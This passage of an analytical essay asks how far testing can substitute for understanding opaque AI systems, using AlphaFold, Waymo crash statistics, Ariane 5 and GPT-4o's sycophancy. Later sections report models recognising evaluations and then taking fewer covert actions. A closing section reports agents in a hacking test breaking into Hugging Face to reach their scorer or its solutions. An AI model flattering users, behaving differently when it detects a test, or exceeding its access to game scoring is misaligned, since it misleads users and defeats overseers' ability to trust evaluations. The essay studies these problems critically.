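AlphaFold's makers also had less established theory to work from than a microscope's makers did. Zakharova cites Humphreys' observation that people can rely on an instrument they don't understand because its makers normally built established theory into it. AlphaFold's developers built in some biological knowledge, but no general theory of how proteins fold, because nobody has one. *AI in Science*, by Žliobaitė (2025), describes a similar change in scientific measurement, from instruments that apply a fixed rule based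 on physics to instruments that learn a rule from data.

AlphaFold therefore seems to fit Koskinen's description. Its developers can explain its general design, but nobody can fully explain why it predicts a particular shape for a particular protein. If step 3 is right, biologists who rely on it have nobody to trust in the required way.

By Peters's standard, the developers did much better. In 2020 they entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a contest held every two years in which entrants predict the shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences. Laboratories have recently determined the shapes but not yet published them, so entrants cannot look them up. *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, a researcher's account written the week after the conference, says that DeepMind's entry two years earlier had been impressive but within the usual expectations of academic progress, and that the new result was very different.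 AlphaFold also gives a confidence score for each part of a structure, so biologists know where to be careful.

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, uses AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample to Koskinen. He argues that scientists can rely on an opaque system without having to trust someone who understands it. They need convincing experimental evidence that the system is reliable for the task, and they need trustworthy researchers to have evaluated it properly. This is close to computational reliabilism, but Ortmann makes explicit that people still have to trust the testers.

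So Hardwig's chain of trust still exists, but with different people in it. Someone who crosses a bridge trusts the engineers to understand it, and engineers who do can calculate what would happen under a load it has never carried. A biologist who uses AlphaFold trusts the organisers of CASP to have run a fair contest, and the laboratories to have determined the proteins' shapes correctly. These people understand the test but not the system, so they can vouch for AlphaFold only on proteins reasonably similar to those in the test.

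Testers also cannot say whether a particular prediction is right. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions directly with X-ray data and found substantial errors in about 10% of the parts with AlphaFold's highest confidence ratings. They recommended treating the predictions as hypotheses and confirming important details by experiment.

Zakharova compares this difficulty to a lottery. Someone who knows that only one ticket in a million wins still doesn't know that their own ticket will lose. Likewise, a biologist may know how often AlphaFold is right without knowing that it is right about this protein. Zakharova also thinks it would be absurd to call a guru's predictions scientific knowledge, even if the guru often predicted correctly which future discoveries would deserve a Nobel Prize. Duede (2022) similarly argues that a good record alone cannot justify relying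 on deep learning.

Zakharova then sets out three claims that cannot all be true:

- AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
- An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from principles that are themselves scientific knowledge.
- Scientific knowledge cannot be completely inaccessible to every human being.

Zakharova rejects the last claim and argues that science as a whole can know the principles AlphaFold uses even though no person does. This seems hard to accept, because it assumes that AlphaFold has found principles of protein folding, when it may have learned many partial regularities that happen to work well together. Even if it has found such principles, they are of little use to a biologist who wants to know when AlphaFold will fail, because nobody can state them.

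Biologists can avoid the dilemma if they only want to know whether to rely on a prediction. If a predicted shape is 90% likely to be right, a biologist can reasonably use it to choose the next experiment, because a mistake would waste a few weeks. The biologist can still insist on a laboratory test before using the prediction for anything that could harm a patient. *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* raises a related concern that the opacity of medical systems, which are often very accurate, may undermine doctors' knowledge when the stakes are high.

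The comparison with a lottery is also slightly unfair to AlphaFold. Every lottery ticket has the same chance of winning, so the odds can't be used to tell one ticket from another. AlphaFold bases each prediction on the protein's sequence, and its confidence score varies with how difficult the protein is. Its predictions are therefore more like readings from a good but fallible thermometer.

However, AlphaFold is a favourable case for Peters and Ortmann, because a laboratory can determine a protein's shape without it. Suppose social scientists use a model to sort a million online posts into abusive and harmless. No laboratory test can settle which posts should count as abusive. The researchers can compare the model's labels for a sample of posts with people's judgements, but people disagree, and the model may apply a standard that nobody chose to the remaining posts. Koskinen's objection is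 much stronger here, because scientists who trust a colleague's classification also trust the colleague's values, and nobody can state the standard that the model applies.

### Human experts as opaque systems

The radiologist example suggests that people may already rely on opaque systems whenever they consult an expert. Crooked Timber makes the point generally, and notes that people's minds are often opaque to each other and sometimes to themselves.

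The best-known evidence for this comes from a study of shoppers that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 people which was the best quality. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, people mentioned qualities such as the knit or the sheerness. Nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have affected them.

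Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by working out what a sensible reason would be, rather than by observing their own thinking. The language model that described the school method for adding 36 and 59 made a similar mistake.

The study has weaknesses. The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks point out that people probably inspected the stockings from left to right, and may have preferred each new pair if it seemed no worse than the last. Position would then have affected them only through the order of inspection, so they could truthfully deny choosing a pair because it was on the right. Their stated reasons would still be wrong, since identical stockings do not differ in sheerness. A shopper's quick choice is also very different from an expert's judgement. A radiologist who learned explicit signs of disease, and later found out which diagnoses were right,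 may understand her own decisions much better.

Bail hearings illustrate the double standard that John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan alleged in 2019. A judge who refuses bail must give reasons, for example that the defendant has fled before, but nobody demands an account of what happened in the judge's brain.

Koskinen answers that this charge does not apply to science. A court accepts a decision that rests partly on the judge's own judgement, whereas scientists are supposed to justify their claims in a way that doesn't depend on what happened in anyone's mind. This is true of much of science, but less true of the radiologist's diagnosis or a botanist's identification of a plant at a glance.

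Even if there is a double standard, people could remove it either by accepting less explanation from algorithms or by demanding more from human experts. Many orchestras have demanded more from experts. They ask candidates to play behind a screen because they doubt that jurors can tell how much a player's appearance influences them. Different standards are also unfair only if there are no relevant differences between people and models, and critics of the comparison have suggested several.

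One difference between trusting people and trusting models is that people share a psychology, so they have some idea of which abilities go together in other people. An examiner who has seen a learner drive well in ordinary traffic doesn't also have to check that the learner would recognise a pedestrian dressed as a chicken. Models do not give people this assurance. Google's image recogniser, for example, labelled a cat as guacamole. A longer record of a model's behaviour makes this difference less important for routine work, because people have often seen how the model behaves in those conditions. The record helps much less in unusual conditions, where a shared psychology is most useful.

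The stocking study limits this reply, though, because the shared psychology that helps people predict what others will do can also make a false explanation sound right. Nisbett and Wilson found that people who only heard about such situations often gave the same explanations as people who had been in them, which suggests that both groups relied on common assumptions.

People can also question an expert, and the answer can affect what the expert does next, even if it is a rationalisation. Peters, who defends the use of opaque AI in science, acknowledges that researchers can adjust their later thinking to fit the explanations they have given, while current explanation programs cannot adjust a model in this way. A radiologist who has told her colleagues that she looks for protein deposits has a reason to look for them next time, and they can hold her to it. Peters replies that developers can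 make such corrections on a model's behalf. They can, but a good record, however long, does not ensure that a model's later outputs will fit the explanations given for earlier ones.

Experts also risk punishment. A surgeon who operates carelessly may lose the right to practise, and patients who know this have some reason to expect care even from a surgeon they have never met. A long record of good results can replace this evidence, since patients who know how often an operation succeeds don't need to infer it from the surgeon's fear of punishment. But a record doesn't give patients anyone to hold responsible after a failure. Wood and Rebera stress that only people can bear moral responsibility, so they want people to keep a prominent role around opaque systems. They also hold that a good person's judgement is hard to turn into rules. They are therefore willing to trust an ability that nobody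 can fully explain, as long as the person who has it can be held responsible for its use.

Finally, people know more about how human experts go wrong than about how models do. Koskinen says that scientists can trust one another's opaque minds because they have developed methods for catching typical human errors. In many drug trials, for example, neither the patients nor the doctors know who is getting the drug, because both might otherwise see the improvement they hope for. Koskinen is not convinced that the tests developers run on AI could come to play the same role. Growing records weaken this reply most, because a carefully kept record shows which mistakes a model makes and how often. Researchers did not know about the toaster sticker until someone made one, but they could then take it into account.

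But a record counts in this way only if it is about the system people are using. Wood and Rebera observe that developers may retrain a system within months or even weeks, replacing it before anyone has finished reviewing it. A surgeon's skills change too, but usually slowly enough that last year's results are a fair guide to this year's.

Copies of a model also make the same mistakes. Suppose two doctors each miss one tumour in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only about one in a hundred, so a second opinion catches most of what the first doctor missed. In practice some tumours are hard for everyone to see, so the benefit is smaller. But if two hospitals use the same model in the same way, a second opinion on the same scan has no benefit, because the model will miss the same tumour again.

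## Testing as a substitute for understanding

Biologists who rely on AlphaFold trust people who tested the system but do not understand it. London concluded from the history of medicine that testing without understanding can be enough, while Koskinen doubts that tests can replace makers who understand what they made. They disagree partly about how much a test can establish, some of which can be calculated.

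### Computational reliabilism

In *Grounds for trust*, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek ask how scientists can be justified in believing the results of a simulation when nobody could follow all its steps. They adapt an answer from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. Unlike a lucky cup from a bad machine, a good cup from a reliable one makes it likely that tomorrow's cup will be good too, even if the drinker knows nothing about how the machine works.

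Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism. On this view, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They name four sources of evidence for this:

- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements of the real world closely enough for the intended use;
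- robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models give the same result;
- the history of successes and failures with the methods used to build the simulation;
- the knowledge of experts, who choose the assumptions and judge whether a result is plausible.

One example of robustness analysis compares two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other whole populations linked by travel. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second simulation had 5 to 10% more of the population falling ill, because it assumed that people within a population mix evenly. Researchers therefore had better grounds for believing the timing of the epidemic than its exact size.

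Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation stronger evidence that a simulation is reliable than expert knowledge, which they rank as rather weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic. They also require researchers to have reasons to think the checks themselves are reliable. For example, a simulation that depends on random numbers is only as reliable as the program that generates them. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of checks ends.

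They were writing about simulations, though they think much of their account extends to other uses of computers. With learned models, verification, which is half of their strongest source, is mostly missing. Verification compares a program with the equations it is supposed to solve, and nobody has written down equations for a language model's answers. Engineers can verify the code that trains the model, but for the trained model they have to depend much more on validation, and therefore on tests.

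### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use. Its chance of getting through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can ask how large p could be before that result became surprising, which usually means it had less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the largest such p is about 3/n.

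After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%, because a system with a higher rate would produce that record less than 5% of the time. The actual rate could be much lower, or even zero.

The rule works well for a spam filter, because a thousand trials are easy to run and a failure rate of 0.3% is good enough. It requires many more trials when failures must be very rare. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. The American death rate from road crashes was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate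 to within 20%, the same cars would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's 55 self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in six years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. That is almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated. They had thought it impossible to drive that far before putting the cars into public use, and Waymo covered most of the distance while carrying passengers.

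Even this record does not establish that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. An Arizona news report, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. The national death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so this one counts even though the Waymo car may have done nothing wrong. Counting one death changes the 3 in the rule to about 4.7 and raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. The national rate also includes country roads and motorways, while Waymo has driven mainly in cities. According to Clubic, the company does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

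Testing reveals much more about common failures. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* gives Waymo's own figures as about 0.42 injury crashes per million kilometres, against 2.34 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate is based on more than 180 crashes, enough to estimate it to within about 15%, so chance cannot explain such a large difference. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over about 50 million driverless miles, and 4.06 for human drivers.

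These numbers do not show what causes the difference. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' objection that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old ones. Some of the benefit may therefore come from automatic emergency braking, which ordinary new cars also have.

### One failure in a billion hours

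Aircraft engineers face a much stricter limit. A common requirement for software that could cause a crash is no more than one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, engineers would have to run the software for 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one machine.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered an even stricter case, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single computer would run for more than a million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

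Engineers can sometimes speed up the testing. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a day in use, and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to about 16 months. But flight control software receives ten or more inputs a second and usually needs most of its computer's capacity to keep up. Testers also have to check whether each answer is right, which can take longer than producing it.

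Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that at least two versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are unrelated, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if the failures had been unrelated, apparently because programmers find the same parts of a problem hard.

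Learned models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A company that uses one model to check another therefore catches fewer errors than it would if the models' errors were independent.

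Some researchers are less pessimistic than Butler and Finelli. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software's reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that engineers can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. These positions are compatible because engineers can show by testing that software fails less than once in ten thousand hours, which takes 30,000 hours of testing, or about four months on ten machines, but they cannot show that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

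### How a theory reduces the need for tests

The 3/n rule depends on four assumptions:

1. The test cases resemble the cases that people will meet in use, and occur in similar proportions.
2. The trials are independent, so each one adds new information.
3. The system stays the same after the test.
4. The system behaves in the same way whether or not someone is testing it.

The rule also treats the system as a black box, but a person who knows how something works can learn far more from each test. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a steel beam will hold. If a rectangular beam rests on its two ends and carries a load F in the middle, the greatest stress is 3FL/(2bh²), where L is the distance between supports, b the width and h the depth. For a beam 4 metres long, 5 cm wide and 10 cm deep, a load of 10,000 newtons (about the weight of a small car) produces a stress of 120 newtons per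 square millimetre.

The engineer may test the beam at 10,000 and 20,000 newtons, but doesn't need to test it at 15,000, because the stress grows in proportion to the load and so must be 180 megapascals. Ordinary structural steel begins to bend permanently at about 250 megapascals, so the engineer also knows that the calculation will stop working just above 20,000 newtons. The formula also applies to beams that nobody has made yet, so the engineer can work out that one twice as deep would have a quarter of the stress under the same load.

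Two tests and a theory thus cover an unlimited number of loads. The tests are still necessary, since the steel may contain a crack, but they only have to confirm that the theory applies to this beam. Nobody has such a theory for an image classifier. If it labels two photographs of a cat correctly, an engineer cannot conclude that it will correctly label a third that differs slightly from both. Google's image recogniser, for example, labelled a slightly altered photograph of a cat as guacamole.

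### Inputs that the tests left out

Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers selected American cities. According to Auto.cz, it excludes motorways, and Waymo points out that those cities rarely get snow, so a very good record in Phoenix is weak evidence of how the cars would perform in Chicago in January. Results can vary even among the cities in the sample. Clubic reports that in the insurers' study, Waymo's cars crashed 4% more often than human drivers in Austin, although far less often overall.

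In May 2026 Waymo paused its motorway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle roadworks. The federal data showed no crashes in Phoenix connected with motorway roadworks, so crash data alone would not have revealed the problem.

Language models can fail on inputs that look ordinary to people. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), Rajeev and colleagues found that adding irrelevant remarks to mathematics problems, such as that cats sleep for most of their lives, more than doubled the chance that a model would give a wrong answer. Newer models may cope better with that remark, since developers now know about it, but a person who knows how to solve the problem can see that no remark about cats could matter. Testers without a theory of the model have to try each kind of distraction.

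Independence is also harder to achieve than it looks. Asking a model the same question a thousand times reveals little about how it answers other questions. If a set of 3,000 test questions consists of 300 topics with ten near-copies each, a perfect score may justify an upper limit on the error rate closer to 1% than to 0.1%.

### A system that keeps changing

The Waymo record that Auto.cz describes begins in 2019. The company has changed its software many times since then, so the 271 million miles combine the records of many versions. The cars drove about 50 million of those miles between April and June 2026. If a single version had driven all 50 million without a death, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit on its death rate of about 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The record therefore can't show that each version is at least as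 safe as the last, though engineers may have other good reasons to think so.

Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could extrapolate from past improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed the first six faults. If this trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to make the program safe enough for an aircraft, and finding the last one would take hundreds of thousands of years, so nobody could confirm in practice that the trend had continued.

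A small update to a learned model can change its behaviour in ways that tests miss. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) reports that the update had done well in automatic tests and that people in a small trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results. None of the tests it used to decide on the release measured flattery.

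A model's behaviour can change even when its weights stay the same. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that faults in the hardware and software running its models had made some of Claude's answers worse for several weeks. In the worst hour, one of these faults sent 16% of requests for one model to misconfigured servers. Anthropic's routine tests had failed to detect the decline that users were complaining about.

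Frequent changes also matter in science. Žliobaitė points out that learned instruments trained on different data may measure the same quantity in systematically different ways, so standardising them takes more than calibration. A laboratory can check an old and a new thermometer against melting ice, but when it retrains a model it may have to repeat most of the original validation.

### Models that recognise tests

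Engineers can usually assume that a beam will behave the same way in use as it did under inspection, but some machines have behaved differently when tested. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and turn their pollution controls fully on. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy when they measured the exhaust of moving cars.

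Volkswagen's engineers wrote that program deliberately, but language models have come to recognise tests without any programmer writing a rule for it, probably in part because their training data include many descriptions of how people test AI. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test as the likelier test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

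Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, investigated this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They measured how often OpenAI's models took covert actions, such as withholding information that mattered to a task, and then trained the models to follow written principles against this. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini.

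But after the training, the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably in a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks and let the models continue from the edited reasoning, and less common when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the test, and the rate in ordinary use could be higher than 0.4%. The experiment does not show how much higher, and the training may still have made a real difference.

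Later measurements suggest that the problem grew as models improved. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from September 2025, Apollo found that the model mentioned being tested in 58% of Apollo's scenarios, compared with 22% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.1. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Apollo had declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo had seen no flagrant misbehaviour in its first tests, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much without a lot more work. These counts include only what models write down, and signs of a test might affect a model's behaviour without appearing in its written reasoning.

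Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests but recognises 90% of them as tests and never misbehaves when it does. Only the other 300 are evidence of how it behaves in use, so the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1% on its failure rate, not 0.1%. If testers don't know what share it recognised, they cannot calculate a limit.

Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, or use records of real conversations. Anthropic's researchers also looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, found patterns of activity associated with recognising a test, and suppressed them. Some kinds of misbehaviour then became more common, although the model generally still behaved better than its predecessors. Like the beam engineer, though to a lesser degree, the researchers used partial knowledge of the mechanism to learn more from the same tests. The method works only to the extent that they identified the right patterns.

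### Checking images of black holes

Astronomers who photograph black holes have no known correct image to check their results against. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to act as a single dish as wide as the Earth. Because there are few telescopes, the data have large gaps, and many very different images would fit the data. To choose among these images, astronomers must make assumptions, for instance that the image is fairly smooth.

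Astronomers on the Event Horizon Telescope project check their images by using several methods with different assumptions. Most versions of the image of the black hole at the centre of our own galaxy showed a ring, but the positions of the bright spots on it depended on the method. The astronomers accepted the ring and treated the spots as products of the processing. They have not yet used machine learning in the project's official imaging papers, but they have a strong reason to try it, because data are arriving faster than they can analyse them. An image from observations made in 2021 did not appear until 2025.

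In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, the philosophers Juliusz Doboszewski and Jamee Elder propose conditions for trusting an opaque method in this work:

- its training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities;
- researchers keep track of the biases that their choices may introduce;
- the method has first proved itself on objects that people have already studied by other means;
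- if researchers use it on something new, its results agree with those of independent methods.

A study of simulated galaxies shows why the range of training data matters. Researchers trained a model on galaxies from one simulation program to estimate how much matter a simulated universe contains from the properties of a single galaxy. Its estimates were accurate to within about 10% for galaxies from that program, but it failed on galaxies from a different one. It had apparently learned something peculiar to the first program, and nobody could easily tell what. If the researchers had tested it only on galaxies from the first program, they would have thought it worked very well.

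The most successful case Doboszewski and Elder discuss is a search for asteroids in old Hubble Space Telescope images. More than 11,000 volunteers marked 1,488 asteroid trails in the images, and researchers used these to train a classifier. It then picked out 2,487 new candidates from the full archive, and scientists confirmed 1,701 of them by eye. Almost a third of the candidates failed this check, but that hardly mattered because the scientists could discard them. But checking the candidates could not show how many trails the classifier had missed.

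Other astronomers have imaged the black hole in the galaxy M87 with a less secure method called PRIMO. Its developers trained it on 30,720 pictures from physical simulations, and it fills gaps in the data using what those pictures have in common. The result is about twice as sharp as the original image. Doboszewski and Elder advise against drawing conclusions from the extra detail, because no independent method can yet confirm whether it is real. PRIMO's developers also published a version blurred to the telescope's normal resolution, which researchers can compare with earlier images.

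Doboszewski and Elder conclude that astronomers do not need to understand how the model works internally if these conditions hold. Their argument is strongest for repeated observations of familiar objects, where older methods can check any surprising result. When astronomers observe something new, the argument depends largely on whether the methods are really independent. PRIMO's training used an estimate of the black hole's mass that came partly from the original image, so agreement between the two images is weaker evidence than it seems. Knight and Leveson's programmers also worked separately, yet they made the same mistakes.

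### Outputs that people can check one by one

All these difficulties matter less if someone can check each output before relying on it. For example, it takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 work, whether a mathematician or an opaque model suggested them.

Formal proofs extend this to difficult mathematics. In a language such as Lean, an author writes every step of a proof so precisely that a computer can check whether it follows from the earlier ones. The part of Lean that does the final checking is small enough for specialists to understand, and other people have written separate checkers to compare with it. Nobody needs to understand the model that produced the proof, or know whether it recognised a test or changed last week. The checker rejects wrong proofs even if they make up 99 of the model's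 100 attempts.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, as it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs. For these, readers need to trust the proof checker and check that the formal statement expresses the theorem they care about. A person still has to do the second part, because formal definitions can be surprising. In Lean's natural numbers, for instance, 3 − 5 equals 0 because they include no negatives, and a careless statement may be true only because of such a convention. But reading a statement is usually far less work than checking a long proof.

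OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, and experts can miss a mistake in a long argument for years. Mathematicians can check the manuscripts by hand or translate them into Lean, but both take time, and the model can produce papers much faster than people can referee them. Until someone has checked a manuscript, readers can judge it only by the model's record on other problems, which may have been easier.

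Most tasks people give learned models are more like these unchecked manuscripts than like the multiplication. A doctor who wants to confirm a model's diagnosis may have to examine the patient from the beginning, which removes much of the reason for using the model. A passenger in a driverless car cannot check a turn before the car makes it. A lawyer can quickly check whether each case a model cites exists, but has no equally simple way to find out whether the model left out a more important one.

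## Finding causes and assigning responsibility after a failure

When people cannot check an output before relying on it, they discover some mistakes only after those mistakes have caused harm. They then want to find the cause, both to prevent another failure and to decide who is responsible. A mechanic who finds air in the brake lines can usually explain why the pedal is soft and fix it the same afternoon, but people investigating a learned model have much less evidence to work with.

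### One number in a rocket

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, swerved off course about 37 seconds after the ignition of its main engine began, then broke up and exploded. The European and French space agencies appointed a board of inquiry under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, which reported five weeks after it started work. Lions (1996), in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, traced the events backwards:

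1. The rocket broke up because it was flying at an angle of more than 20 degrees to the oncoming air.
2. It had turned because its engine nozzles had swivelled as far as they could.
3. The main computer had ordered this in response to numbers from a guidance unit. It treated them as flight data, but some of them were a diagnostic message.
4. The unit sent the message because its own computer had shut down after an error. An identical backup unit had shut down about a twentieth of a second earlier for the same reason.
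5. The error occurred when the unit's program tried to convert a number into a format that was too small for it.

The number was related to the rocket's horizontal speed. The program stored it in a format that allows enormous values, then tried to convert it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. Engineers had written the program for Ariane 4, whose flight path kept the number below this limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, so the number exceeded the limit.

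The calculation was useless by then. It helped to align the guidance unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could restart an interrupted countdown without realigning the unit, which took 45 minutes or more. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they were reluctant to change software that worked well.

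The board also found out why the program had no protection against the error. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause such an error, but they protected only four because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They thought the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Nobody had recorded this reasoning in the code, and the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification. As a result, nobody checked the reasoning against the new rocket. Naur had warned that such reasons are lost when programmers leave, but the board could still learn them.

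Three kinds of evidence supported the board's account. Searchers recovered both guidance units near the launch pad, and the units' memories showed what had happened inside them. The code was consistent with the account, and a simulation using the rocket's actual flight path reproduced the failure. The board considered the technical causes established "beyond reasonable doubt".

Each link in the chain also suggested a repair. Engineers could protect the conversion, switch off the alignment program at lift-off, or have a guidance unit keep sending its best estimate after an error. The last repair corrected the designers' assumption that hardware would fail at random and the second unit would take over. Both units ran the same program, as FirstEnergy's two servers did in the 2003 blackout. Lions also recommended that engineers search all the flight software for unstated assumptions about the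 size of numbers, which they could do because they knew exactly what the mistake was.

Even an explanation that complete covered only one failure. The next Ariane 5, launched in October 1997, reached too low an orbit because an unrelated problem made the rocket roll.

### The causes of GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI published two explanations of the April 2025 update that caused GPT-4o to flatter its users. In the first, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how that could have happened.

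In one stage of training, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the training program scores them by several measures, such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe, then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them, and OpenAI believed that its changes had together weakened the main measure, which had been limiting flattery.

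A small change in how the measures are weighted can change which response wins. Suppose an honest response scores 8 on the main measure and 5 with users, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main measure counts for 80% of the total, the honest response wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for 60%, the flattering one wins by 7.2 to 6.8.

OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and wrote that each of several changes "may have played a part". The flattery became noticeable when the update appeared, which is good evidence that something in the update was responsible. To find out which changes mattered, OpenAI would have had to train versions of the model with different combinations of them. Testing every combination of four changes would require 16 versions. Testing the changes one at a time would not be enough, because OpenAI had already done that and each had looked beneficial.

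Even those 16 versions would show only which training changes produced the flattery. They would not show how the model works out what a user wants to hear, or whether the same mechanism makes it praise a bad poem and encourage someone's anger. OpenAI's report does not explain this. It is as if Lions had found that Ariane 5 failed after engineers installed software from Ariane 4, suspected that the two were incompatible, and recommended flying the older rocket. That advice would have been sensible, but it would not have led anyone to the number conversion. Interpretability methods might eventually explain the mechanism behind the flattery.

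The programmer Simon Willison had criticised the first explanation as thin. Willison (2025) was delighted with the second and compared it to a good postmortem of a computer outage. The comparison fits the part of the explanation that describes how OpenAI tests and releases models. But Cloudflare's engineers could trace their outage to a particular file, and OpenAI could not point to anything as specific inside GPT-4o.

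OpenAI could be much more definite about its own conduct. It called releasing the update "the wrong call", and promised to add tests for flattery and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release. These remedies could work on future models whatever causes the flattery, but the new tests cover only the fault OpenAI now knows about.

### Inferring motives from what models write

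In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They did this during a test of their hacking skills. Investigators could read the reasoning the agents had written as they worked and the messages they had sent each other.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) uses about 1,300 records of individual agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. To study motives, they selected the 100 agents that joined the intrusion during the busiest hour for joining, and had an AI model label the reasons in each agent's record. An agent could have several reasons:

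- 97 wanted access to the program that would score their test, or information about it;
- 89 wanted solutions to their tasks or records of earlier attempts;
- 21 wanted to help other agents.

When the AI model had to choose each agent's main motive, it chose the scoring program for about 60 agents and solutions or earlier records for about 30. METR warned that these two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the agents had tried to cheat by finding the solutions. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the solutions would remove the temptation for an agent that wanted to copy them, but not for one that wanted to learn how to fool the scorer. The commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* complains that OpenAI's report quotes essentially none of the models' reasoning, which makes it hard for readers to judge between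 the two accounts.

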